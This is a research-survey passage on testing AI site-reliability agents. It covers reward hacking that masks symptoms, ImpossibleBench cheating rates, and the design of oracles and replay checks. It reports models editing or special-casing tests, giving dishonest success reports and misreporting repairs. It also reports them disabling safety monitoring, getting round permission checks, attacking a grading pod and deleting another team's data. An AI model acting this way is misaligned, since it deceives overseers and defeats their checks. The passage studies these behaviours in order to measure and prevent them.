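In SREGym, the agent faces one failure scenario at a time and is told that something is wrong. Tian and colleagues removed both advantages in SRE-Marathon, where about 60 faults hit a live system over an hour, followed by a 30-minute observation period. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes before the testers remove it, and on average about six are active at once. The agent wakes every two minutes, reads the alerts so far and has 110 seconds to act.

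Tian and colleagues count a repair as successful if the agent acted on an affected service, the symptom disappeared, and it stayed away until they removed the fault. They inspect the faulty code or setting only if the symptom never appeared. This test is lenient. The leak from the earlier example takes six hours to crash the service, so a restart would count as a repair in a 12-minute test.

Even so, the agents repaired almost none of the faults. Tian and colleagues tested nine methods that use a language model, each with two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. None repaired more than 2.3% of the faults with either model. The tenth method, Runbook, uses no language model. It follows a fixed table that matches each alert to an action, such as rolling back if requests fail or restarting if a program crashes. Runbook had the highest repair rate, 2.4%, which is only about four faults.

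With Kimi K2.5, most methods directed more than half of their actions at a service with an active fault, so the agents did not usually fail by choosing the wrong service. But ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, directed 44 of its 46 actions at services whose faults it never repaired. OpenSRE, an open-source SRE agent, did the same with 28 of its 30 actions.

Two runs with the same type of fault show how this happens. In each, a service was trying to start from a version that didn't exist, and the right fix was to roll it back. Keep-agent, which groups alerts by fixed rules before it consults a model, did so about three minutes after the fault began. Claude Code also found the right service, but it first made two useless configuration changes and proposed a third change that the test system rejected. It started the rollback two minutes before the testers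 removed the fault, too late for the repair to take effect.

Time pressure explains much of this. For methods that repaired any faults, the median repair came 7 to 13 minutes after the fault began, about as long as most faults lasted. Tian and colleagues also ran ReAct with only five faults, which stayed active until the end of the run, and it repaired 50% of them. It repaired 18% with ten faults and 0.6% in the full marathon. The shorter runs also differed in other ways, including how often the agent woke up, so the number of faults may not explain the whole decline.

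The runs with five faults also give a rough check on the SREGym results. ReAct repaired 50% of the faults but correctly identified the service and the faulty item for only 20%. It therefore repaired at least 30% of the faults without a correct diagnosis, which is at least 60% of its repairs. Part of this is due to the scoring, since a correct diagnosis gets no credit unless it uses names on the researchers' list.

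Tian and colleagues also measured how much of the users' traffic failed or was slow, as a percentage of the amount in a run where nobody did anything. The results range from 77%, which is better than doing nothing, to 151%, which is worse, but much of this variation may be chance. OpsMem with Kimi K2.5 came out at 124% after taking only five actions in three runs, and it is hard to see how so few actions could do that much damage.

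### Results from newer models

The models in both studies are no longer among the best. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report newer results in *Introducing Devin Oncall*, using SREGym-Lite, a smaller set of 17 faults. They work for Cognition, which sells the SRE agent that the post announces. Each score is the share of runs in which an agent both diagnosed and mitigated the failure, based on the best published result for each model as of October 15, 2026.

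| Model | Agent | Diagnosed and mitigated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | CloudThinker | 76.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Devin Oncall | 85.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Devin Oncall | 94.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Devin Oncall | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Devin Oncall | 100% |

The Devin results are Cognition's own, but CloudThinker, a different agent, also reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra on the public leaderboard. A perfect score means that every mitigation followed a correct diagnosis. The small set doesn't seem especially easy, since Claude Code scored lower on it with Sonnet 5 than on the full set with the older Sonnet 4.6. The newest models are therefore much better at this kind of problem, and the shares from May 2026 probably overstate how often these models repair a failure they have misdiagnosed.

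However, 17 faults is a small sample. An agent that fails on 16% of such faults would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 17 right. The faults may also be fairly easy to recognise from the state of the system. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026), by SREGym's own researchers, tested a method without an agent. A program collects evidence from the system and lists possible causes, and a tool called Jev picks one. On a version of the set with 21 faults, this method got 80 of 105 diagnoses right, with a median time of under 15 seconds.

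Models did much worse on Traversal's recent *ORCA-Bench*, which has 1,079 expert-validated incidents in a system of 19 services with 50 GB of records. The best models named the right root cause only 25% of the time, and models gave an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. The benchmark dates from July 2026, so it probably didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and it tests only diagnosis. Rachleff and colleagues are selling a product and advertising a perfect score, but they still report the same habit that Clark and colleagues saw in SREGym. They write that agents in real production systems "still stop at the first plausible root cause", and that an engineer has to tell them to dig deeper.

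## When the agent works on the alert or the test instead of the fault

An agent that stops at the first plausible cause has misdiagnosed the fault. Another agent might diagnose the fault correctly, or be able to, and still do only what clears the alert or passes the test. Suppose two agents receive the memory alert from the leaking service. One blames a burst of traffic, restarts the service and reports it as fixed. The other finds the leak, but only restarts the service because that clears the alert, and gives the same report. In both cases, the service crashes again six hours later.

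Better evidence or more knowledge of how leaks behave could help the agent that blamed the traffic, but would do little for the agent that found the leak, because that agent is working towards the signal someone uses to judge success. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the job the score is supposed to measure. Training can produce this behaviour whether or not the agent has anything like an intention to deceive, although the term suggests a deliberate trick.

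### Why training can favour masking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices from high-scoring attempts more likely. A developer can base the score on tests for a coding agent, or on alerts for an SRE agent.

In an invented example, an agent earns 1 point if the memory alert is clear half an hour after it finishes, and loses 0.01 points for each step it takes. A restart takes 5 steps. Finding and repairing the leak takes 30. Both clear the alert, so the scores are

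restart: 1 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.95

repair: 1 − 30 × 0.01 = 0.70

If the agent starts out choosing restarts and repairs equally often, its average score is 0.825. A restart scores 0.125 above that average and a repair 0.125 below it, so training makes restarts more common. This calculation doesn't depend on what the agent has worked out about the leak.

Without the penalty for steps, a successful repair and a restart would each earn 1 point, so training would favor neither. But repairs don't always succeed. If the agent completes only 60% of the repairs it attempts, an attempt earns 0.6 points on average, while a restart still earns 1.

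A better check can make training favour repairs over restarts. Suppose the check detects the remaining leak after a share *q* of the restarts and gives those attempts no point. After the step penalty, a restart now earns (1 − *q*) − 0.05 on average. A repair that always succeeds earns 0.70, so training favours it if *q* is above 0.25. The check must be more reliable when the fault is harder to repair. For example, a repair that takes 30 steps and succeeds 60% of the time earns 0.30 on average, so *q* must be above 0.65.

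Training like this could also produce an agent that restarts services by habit without ever diagnosing the fault. Some of the SREGym agents may have been doing this when they matched a familiar symptom to an action that worked.

According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

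### Tests that no honest solution can pass

When a patch passes its tests but is wrong, as with the silenced code warnings described earlier, it is hard to tell whether the agent misunderstood the problem or settled for passing the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reduces this uncertainty by using tests that contradict the task.

The researchers used a model to alter the tests for 103 hard programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and 349 real software issues from another, SWE-bench. In the "one-off" version, they changed one test to require a wrong answer. For example, the test requires a function to return 3 when the description implies it should return 2. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added one that requires a different answer for the same input, so no program can pass both without cheating. For SWE-bench, they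 discarded altered tests that passed with the developers' own fix or with no fix at all.

The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed not to edit them, to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore counted as cheating, and the ideal score was 0%.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The eight models cheated on an average of 38% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly altered the tests, while OpenAI's models mostly wrote code that treated the tests as special cases.

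Misunderstanding could still explain part of the one-off figure, since an agent may take a single odd test as a sign of what the developers want. That mistake is harder to make when two tests contradict each other, which may be why GPT-5 cheated less on the conflicting tasks.

Zhong and colleagues then changed the working conditions, with these results on the conflicting tasks:

| Change | Benchmark | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
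|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent end the task by asking for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Let the agent end the task by asking for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Replace loose instructions with strict ones | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Replace loose instructions with strict ones | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Replace loose instructions with strict ones | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |

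The best evidence here that models exploit tests they can recognise as wrong comes from letting the agent ask for a human. GPT-5 already had instructions to stop if a test was wrong, but the standard set-up kept returning the failed tests and gave it no way to end the task. Once it could ask for a human, most of the cheating disappeared. GPT-5 could apparently identify many of the bad tests, and cheated when passing them was the only way to finish successfully.

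Models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier, which is also evidence against the idea that they cheat simply because they lack ability. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on harder tasks, agents may need more time just to understand the code, even when attempting a shortcut.

Claude Opus 4.1 is harder to interpret, because the option to ask for a human had much less effect on it. In one run, it was asked to make a database tool use the current names of two settings instead of the outdated ones. The altered test required the outdated name to take priority if both were present. The agent wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Claude Opus 4, an earlier model they used to look for cheating, accepted the explanation.

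Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped agents from editing them, though agents could still write code that handled the tests as special cases.

ImpossibleBench measures what an agent does when it can pass only by cheating, so these percentages are not rates of symptom masking. An agent troubleshooting a leaking service can usually either repair the leak or report that it remains. An agent that cheats when it can't pass honestly might still make a repair when it can.

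### Results from newer models

Anthropic now gives its own models impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, includes the following cheating rates. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.)

| Impossible task | Instruction against cheating | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problem | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
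| Coding problem | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Task using a computer's screen | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Task using a computer's screen | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated less than the older model, Opus 4.6, in every comparison, but it still cheated on a fifth of the coding problems when told not to. On the screen tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with that instruction than without it, so a warning that works for one model may not work for another.

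Newer models have appeared since, and Anthropic has added impossible tasks to its alignment tests (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). An outside comparison suggests that the best models now cheat much less. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and ran each variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

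In one of Gray Swan's examples, which is close to an SRE agent's work, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The test's rates include this kind of damage as well as tampering with the scorer, so they aren't comparable with those from ImpossibleBench. But models differ enough on the same test that a result for one is weak evidence about an agent running on another.

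A restart counts as a mitigation if the agent says that the fault remains, so honest reporting matters as much as the action. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), which describes Anthropic's system card for those models, reports that 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries of failing coding sessions were dishonest, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. Several of the SREGym results come from agents that use Sonnet 4.6, so those agents' reports of success are worth checking. The lower rate for Fable 5 is encouraging, although Digital Applied also notes that the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being graded.

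Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 adds some evidence from real work inside the company. Monitoring caught the model getting round safety controls or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic judged that the model did this to complete the user's task and had no separate goal of its own. We would expect this from an agent that works towards a signal of success, though the figure covers only the cases that were caught.

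ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes a report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine coding work, including a repair. OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" for this.

### An experiment that separates the explanations

To find out why an SRE agent masks a symptom, an experimenter needs to know what the agent had worked out before it acted. The experimenter injects a known fault and gives the agent read-only access. The agent investigates and submits a written diagnosis, which it can't change later. Only then does it get permission to act, along with one of two definitions of success, which the experimenter picks at random:

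- **Alert condition:** the agent succeeds if the alert clears, so masking would earn full marks.
- **Replay condition:** the agent succeeds if the service survives a replay of the conditions that produced the failure, so masking would earn nothing.

A run counts as masked if the fault remains but the agent reports it as fixed. The important comparison is between the two conditions, among runs with a correct diagnosis. Because the condition is chosen at random after the diagnosis, these runs should be about equally difficult in both.

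If agents mask faults mainly because they misdiagnose them, most masking will follow wrong diagnoses, and agents that named the true cause will mask it about as often under either definition of success. If agents are working towards the signal instead of fixing the fault, those that named the true cause will often mask it in the alert condition but rarely in the replay condition.

A third possible result is that agents name the cause but still mask it, and do so equally often in both conditions. They might lack the skill to repair the fault. To check, the experimenter can tell the agent what the fault is and ask only for the repair, then exclude any faults it can't fix. If masking continues on the remaining faults, training may have made masking a habit that persists when the definition of success changes. Testing that properly would require training two copies of a model, one under each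 definition of success.

The agent has to write its diagnosis before the fix, because otherwise it could write one that justifies what it has already done. Asking it afterwards what it did is also unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal the cheating either, since Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among its most capable models at controlling what that reasoning contains.

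Asking for a diagnosis could itself change the outcome, though. An agent that has just written "memory leak" may be more likely to repair the leak than one that goes straight from the alert to a restart. The experimenter could test this by adding a third group of runs with no request for a diagnosis. If the request does make repairs more likely, the main experiment will underestimate masking in ordinary use, but asking for a diagnosis will also be a simple way to reduce it.

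The experiment needn't be very large. Detecting a fall in masking from 30% to 10% would take about 60 correct diagnoses in each condition, or somewhat more if many runs share the same fault. Claude Code produced about 196 correct diagnoses in its 270 SREGym runs without noise, which would give about 98 for each of two conditions.

SREGym already has half of this design, since its agents submit a diagnosis before attempting a repair. But Clark and colleagues didn't vary whether masking would count as success, and their published results don't separate masked faults from other failed repairs. ImpossibleBench varied the agents' instructions and options, but it covers only coding and doesn't require a diagnosis first. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full experiment on SRE agents.

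## Testing whether the repaired system still contains the fault

Any test of a repair needs an oracle, the check that decides whether the repair counts as correct. If the only check is whether the alert has cleared, an agent can pass by restarting things. Chen and colleagues found this when they ran their agent, Stratus, on the 18 repair problems in ITBench, IBM's collection of staged IT failures.

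### How restarts passed ITBench

With GPT-4o, Stratus solved nine of the 18 problems. In eight problems, it cleared the alert by restarting the failing pods one by one. (A pod is the smallest unit Kubernetes starts and stops, usually one running copy of a program.) Chen and colleagues warn that restarting pods may not work on real faults that persist, such as wrong settings or defective hardware.

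Chen and colleagues didn't test a bare restart loop, as their agent tried other changes too. They explain that the program injecting the fault couldn't recognise a pod after it restarted, so the restart removed the injected fault as well as the alert. Clark and colleagues' later description of this as a restart loop that leaves the defect in place is therefore not quite accurate. ITBench had two weaknesses. It judged repairs mainly by whether an alert was still firing, and some of its faults disappeared after a restart. A stricter oracle alone wouldn't have caught these restarts, because the fault was already gone.

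The loophole also hid the value of Stratus's ability to undo failed changes. Without that ability, its success rate fell from 69% to 23% on AIOpsLab, another benchmark, but stayed at 50% on ITBench because restarting pods was enough.

ITBench seems to have kept its alert check. The project page for IBM's *ITBench* (2025) lists new scenarios and a way to record and replay incidents, but no change to how it judges repairs. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, September 2026) compares benchmarks and still describes ITBench as counting a failure as mitigated when its alert clears. A newer version, *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026), avoids the problem by not testing repairs. It gives models saved records of 59 incidents and scores only the diagnosis.

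Some advice for people who build agents has the same weakness. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, studied 310 records of agents working on ITBench and found that incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure. They sensibly recommend requiring outside evidence before an agent can stop, but one of their examples of such evidence is a cleared alert.

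### Planting the fault

In a fault-injection test, the tester records how a healthy system behaves, introduces a known fault and confirms that the failure occurs, all before the agent starts work. Tseng and colleagues run a probe after each injection to confirm that the fault has taken effect. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) verified the failure in each of the 754 *Cloud-OpsBench* cases on a live system before including the case. Without this check, an agent could get credit for repairing a fault that never took effect.

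Benchmarks should inject faults rather than just symptoms. Some testing tools only produce symptoms, by killing programs, dropping network packets or slowing down processors. Clark and colleagues object that the only way to "repair" such a failure is to stop the tool, and they count 6 of ITBench's 36 SRE scenarios that work this way. SREGym instead plants defects such as wrong settings, buggy code and bad disk sectors. If a defect survives a restart, a test can detect agents that only restart things, but not agents that find the injector and switch it off.

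**The injector should be hidden from the agent.** In AIOpsLab and ITBench, the injector runs as a pod that an agent can identify and disable. SREGym hides it behind a proxy. A visible injector also makes diagnoses harder to score. Some models on ITBench-AA lost points for naming the fault-injection controller as a cause. The controller had started the failure, but a real outage doesn't have one.

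Agents can also attack the oracle. In an early version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the pod that did the grading. Fu and colleagues attribute this to their own design, which left out the criteria for submitting a repair. A tester therefore has to keep both the injector and the oracle out of the agent's reach.

**Cases with no fault** catch agents that always find something to repair, as some did on the healthy networks in FaulT-Bench. They can't measure masking, because there is no fault to mask. Of the 13 benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compare, including their own, only ORCA-Bench fully meets the requirement to include such cases, which make up 195 of its 1,079. One useful variety is an alert whose threshold is too low. The right response is to correct the alert, so an agent fails if it restarts the service instead or if it never changes alerts.

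### Checking the result

**A test for the fault should check the state of the system, not only the alert.** In one problem that Chen and colleagues describe, a service was running the wrong program. All of its pods looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. Stratus checks alerts, pods and requests together, and the failed requests showed that something was still wrong. After Stratus corrected the program, all 120 requests in the next check succeeded. But these checks only cover the present, so a leaking service that has just restarted would pass all three.

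**One test is to recreate the conditions that caused the failure.** For SREGym's retry storm, this means sending 3,000 requests a second and briefly overloading the processors again. The tester should do the same to an unrepaired copy, since surviving a replay means little if the unrepaired copy survives it too. Wang and colleagues note that the same injected fault can vary in severity, duration and scope between live runs, so one replay may not be enough. If each replay has a 60% chance of bringing down an unrepaired copy, the chance that at least one of three independent replays will do so is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

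**Testing variants of the trigger.** A patch may block only the exact input or load that caused the failure. Varying that input or load would expose such a patch, but it would not expose the guard in the shop example, which stops every crash and leaves the price wrong.

The tester first removes temporary measures, such as extra copies of a service, traffic limits and scheduled restarts, having decided beforehand what counts as temporary. For example, a higher memory limit is a stopgap for a leak, but it is the right repair for a service that never had enough memory.

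**A check needs to run longer than the failure takes to return.** After a restart, the leaking service from the earlier example uses 800 MB and gains 200 MB an hour, so it reaches 1,000 MB by the end of a one-hour check. It crashes at 2,000 MB, five hours after the check ends. Incident-Arena monitors the system for 180 seconds, in which the leak would add 10 MB.

Some failures return at random instead of on a schedule. If they occur at a steady average rate, with *T* hours between them on average, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is

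P(no failure) = *e*^(−*t*/*T*)

If failures are six hours apart on average, a six-hour wait would miss the fault 37% of the time and an 18-hour wait would miss it 5% of the time. The tester can sometimes shorten the wait. If the leak grows with the number of requests, twelve times the normal traffic would crash the service in half an hour. The tester would also have to show that a properly repaired copy survives that load.

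To check that the agent left alerts and tests intact, the tester can compare them with copies saved before it started. This catches a raised threshold or a deleted test immediately, but not code that treats the test as a special case.

The table below applies five of these checks to four false fixes for the leak. Each of them also restarts the service.

| Check | Restart only | Raise alert threshold to 2,500 MB | Schedule a restart every five hours | Raise memory limit to 6,000 MB |
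|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert is quiet after one hour | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Requests succeed after one hour | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| No crash in eight hours of the original traffic | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| The same, without scheduled restarts and with the old memory limit | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Alert rule matches the saved copy | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |

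Incident-Arena shows how much difference later checks can make. Fu and colleagues planted faults in three applications: an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat service. Ten models attempted 20 tasks in 3,000 runs of up to an hour each. The first set of checks measured errors, delays and completed requests under fresh traffic. The second set restarted the affected service or repeated the trigger, then checked whether the repair was still in place, whether the agent had changed anything it shouldn't have, and whether protected data was intact.

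Of the 2,129 runs that passed the first set, 990 (47%) failed the second. A run could repair the fault and still fail the second set for changing an unrelated setting, so 47% isn't a masking rate. But in 782 of the failed runs, the agent's change was in place when the agent finished and was lost after a restart or the next trigger.

On the 12 tasks with more than one planted fault, agents carried out only part of the reference repair in 595 runs. They declared the job complete in 549 of these runs, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

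The models were recent, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, passed 59% of its runs. It had scored 100% on SREGym-Lite, but with other agents and different tasks, so the stricter checks may explain only part of the gap.

A restart is a good check for some faults but not others. If the agent corrected a setting only in the running process, a restart exposes this because the setting reverts. But a restart would help hide the memory leak, because the service would run for another six hours before failing.

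Fu and colleagues also tested whether a brief success could mislead an agent. They made a version of one task in which an outside process put a database fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved. Each time, it had made a test write that succeeded before the fault returned. The oracle, which monitored the database for longer, rejected all 11 reports. On the normal version of the task, the agent repaired the fault and correctly reported the repair in all 17 runs.

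### The masking rate

A tester can summarise these results as the masking rate, the share of apparently successful repairs that leave the fault in place:

masking rate = P(fault remains | symptom cleared)

The tester should count honest mitigations separately.

Suppose that an agent works on 200 staged incidents. It clears the symptom in 150 and reports all of these as fixed. When the tester recreates the trigger, 30 of the 150 fail again. The masking rate is 30/150 = 20%, with a 95% interval of

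0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 150) = 0.20 ± 0.064

or about 14 to 26%. Judged by the alert, the agent succeeded in 75% of the incidents. Judged by the replay, it succeeded in 120 of 200, or 60%.

Now suppose that 12 of the 30 hidden faults are leaks that take six hours to cause a crash. A one-hour check would miss these leaks and find only the other 18 faults. The resulting masking rate of 12% would make the agent look much better than it is.

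The replay may also miss faults or fail sound repairs. Let *m* be the true masking rate, *s* the chance that the replay exposes a remaining fault, and *f* the chance that it fails a repaired system. The observed rate *r* is then

*r* = *sm* + *f*(1 − *m*)

which gives

*m* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If the replay exposes 80% of remaining faults and never fails a sound repair, an observed failure rate of 20% implies that 25% of repairs still contain the fault.

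Two control runs help to estimate *s* and *f*. In one, the tester leaves the faulty system alone, and it should fail the check. In the other, the tester applies a known good repair, and the system should pass. Fu and colleagues ran both controls on each of their 20 tasks and got the right result every time. However, an untouched fault may be easier to expose than a masked one, because a service that has just restarted takes longer to fail. The ITBench result suggests adding a third control, a script that only restarts things. If the script passes, either the fault doesn't persist or the check is too weak.

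Testers can also inject faults into the oracle, the code that scores the agent's work. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes eight checks for finding defects in an agent benchmark's oracle. The researchers planted seven kinds of defect, one at a time, in the oracles for three sets of tasks, two of which share scoring code. The checks found every kind of defect at least once in each set. They caught 56 of the 63 individual cases, and six of the other seven were unresolved.

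The 14 to 26% interval assumes that the 150 results are independent. They wouldn't be if the tester ran 20 faults ten times each, and the real uncertainty would be greater. GPT-6 Astra's 59% on Incident-Arena comes from 300 runs, which would give an interval of about 53 to 65% if the runs were independent. Fu and colleagues accounted for having only 20 tasks and got 43 to 74%. Adding new faults is therefore usually more useful than repeating old ones.

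The masking rate leaves out the 50 incidents in which the symptom never cleared, but the agent may have removed the fault in some of them. In Incident-Arena, agents carried out every step of the reference repair in 1,638 runs, and 340 of those runs failed only because the service hadn't recovered. Sometimes a backlog was still clearing. More often, the agent also needed to repair damage the fault had already done, such as duplicate records.

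### Two faults behind one alert

An agent can pass a repair test without diagnosing the fault if its usual fix, such as a rollback, happens to suit that fault. A tester can detect this by testing the agent on two faults that produce the same alert but need different repairs.

In two invented cases, a service gets a new release and a change to its cache settings on the same morning, and six hours later an alert reports that memory has reached its limit. In the first, the release leaks memory and the new setting is harmless. In the second, the release is harmless and the new setting stops the cache from discarding old data. The agent can tell the cases apart by checking what fills the memory.

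Rolling back the release repairs only the first fault, and restoring the setting repairs only the second. Either action restarts the service and clears the alert whichever fault is present, so the tester has to run the original traffic for more than six hours before scoring the repair.

| Strategy | Release at fault | Setting at fault | Incidents passed | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always restart | Fails | Fails | 0% | 0% |
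| Always roll back | Passes | Fails | 50% | 0% |
| Choose one repair at random | Passes half the time | Passes half the time | 50% | 25% |
| Find the cause and repair it | Passes | Passes | 100% | 100% |
| Always do both repairs | Passes | Passes | 100% | 100% |

The pair score counts only the pairs in which the agent repairs both faults. Suppose an agent finds the cause in a share *d* of pairs and rolls back the release in the rest, which repairs only one of the two faults. It passes *d* + (1 − *d*)/2 of the incidents but only *d* of the pairs. An agent that passes 80% of incidents this way passes 60% of pairs, and the pair score better measures how often it found the cause.

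As the last row of the table shows, an agent can pass by making both repairs every time. The tester can catch this by failing runs that include unnecessary changes, as Incident-Arena does. It can also help to add a third case where the same alert fires because its threshold is too low, so neither repair is right.

A fixed script is a good way to check the pairs themselves. For example, the Runbook method that Tian and colleagues tested picks its action from the alert alone, so it should never pass both halves of a pair. If it does, either the two alerts differ or one action repairs both faults.

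### Limits of staged repairs

A fault often has more than one acceptable repair. Someone could fix a leak by patching the code, removing the feature that leaks or restoring an older version. A test that requires one of these changes would reject the other two, so it is usually better to check how the system behaves. In Incident-Arena, 73 of the 1,329 runs without the full reference repair still passed. But the benchmark also limits what agents can change, and 448 failures involved a change outside those limits. Some of these may have been sound repairs that its developers hadn't anticipated.

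Testing people on the same problems can show whether a strict oracle is fair. Fu and colleagues cite a database benchmark, DBA-Bench, that also checks for side effects. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its cases, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method, so the automated methods' low scores can't be due entirely to an impossible test.

Injected faults may also differ from real ones. Testers can plant only the faults they think of, and they plant them in a system they know was healthy beforehand. Real systems already contain other flaws, as Cook argues, and may never have had a fully healthy state to return to. The range of faults can also be narrow. In Incident-Arena, 13 of the 20 tasks use the chat service, which Fu and colleagues built. A masking rate from such a test is therefore more useful for comparing agents on the same faults than for predicting how often an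 agent will mask faults elsewhere.

The resources needed for live runs are another limit. Wang and colleagues note that every live run needs a clean system, a warm-up period, a verified fault and a full reset afterwards. They use saved snapshots instead, which take fewer resources and give every agent the same evidence but can't be used to test whether a repair works. In the invented example, replaying all 150 cleared incidents for eight hours each would take 1,200 hours of running time. Replaying a random 50 would take 400 hours, but the confidence interval around a rate of 20% would widen from about ±6 points to ±11.

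Finally, an agent that suspects it is being tested might repair the fault carefully, but settle for a restart in ordinary work. Fu and colleagues cite a finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, could distinguish tests from real use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They wrote their instructions plainly and left out unnecessary detail to make the tasks look less like tests. To find out whether recognising a test affects masking, a tester could give the same agent the same faults repeatedly, add obvious signs of a test to randomly chosen runs, and compare the masking rates with and without those signs.

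## Scoring the diagnosis and the investigation behind it

Testing agents on pairs of faults exposes some of the repairs that succeed by luck. A tester can also score the diagnosis directly, which is necessary if the agent only investigates and an engineer does the repair. A wrong diagnosis can do harm even after a successful repair, because it goes into the incident record and may mislead whoever handles the next failure.

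An agent can reach a correct diagnosis by luck. One that always blames the latest release will often be right without investigating anything. The diagnosis and the investigation therefore need separate scores.

### Naming the symptom instead of the cause

The cheapest way to score a written diagnosis is to measure how closely its wording matches a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a standard measure, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If the sequence has *L* words and the two texts have *m* and *n* words, a common version of the score is

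2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

Suppose the reference diagnosis is "Checkout requests failed due to a memory leak in the cart service". One agent answers "Checkout requests failed due to a network fault in the payment service". This names the wrong fault and the wrong service, but it shares nine words with the reference in the same order, so it scores 18/24 = 0.75. Another agent answers "The cart never frees memory, so checkout stops working". This is right, but the longest sequence it shares with the reference is "the cart", so it scores 4/21 = 0.19.

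Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CloudIR-Bench*, found the same problem with real incidents. They collected 950 public incident reports from Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, removed sentences that revealed the cause, and had eight models predict the root cause from a summary. In one incident, a configuration change in a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, stopped Google's customers from attaching files to support cases. The model correctly wrote that file uploads had failed but attributed the failure to an unspecified "backend service, API, or database", and its answer still got high scores. Tran and colleagues explain that reference answers often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. Because the summary usually mentions A, a model can earn credit for repeating it while missing B.

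A high score for similarity in meaning is also poor evidence of a correct diagnosis. GPT-4.1 averaged 80 to 82 out of 100 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare texts, but annotators who checked 125 of its predictions by hand judged only 34 (27%) correct. Across the three models they checked, 99 of 375 predictions (26.4%) were correct, and only seven of those answers matched the reference precisely. The models had no tools and saw only a summary, so these results don't show how well an agent would do if it could investigate.

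The model that is best at recognising symptoms may not be the best at finding causes. In *AutoEmpirical*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave several older models 684 bug reports from deep-learning software written in JavaScript and asked them to choose each bug's symptom and root cause from fixed lists. GPT-4o was by far the best at symptoms, but Gemini 2.5 was the best at causes, with only 49% correct. A score that combines the two could therefore rank the models in the wrong order for finding causes. Yu and colleagues suspect that the models struggled with causes because the reports often lacked the relevant code.

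ORCA-Bench gives some support to that explanation. According to Traversal's summary of the benchmark, removing access to the source code lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points for all five models tested. Traversal also reports that agents often settled on the most visible symptom instead of tracing the failure to its origin, but gives no figure for this. The 25% accuracy mentioned earlier is the share of medium-difficulty incidents in which the best model named every root cause. With vague reports such as "users are reporting site issues", the best result was 10%. Traversal sells an SRE agent, so it has an interest in showing that a good model alone isn't enough.

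When a judge scores the location and type of the fault separately, as SREGym's nine-question judge does, a diagnosis that only repeats the symptom gets no credit for either.

### Scoring the path from fault to symptom

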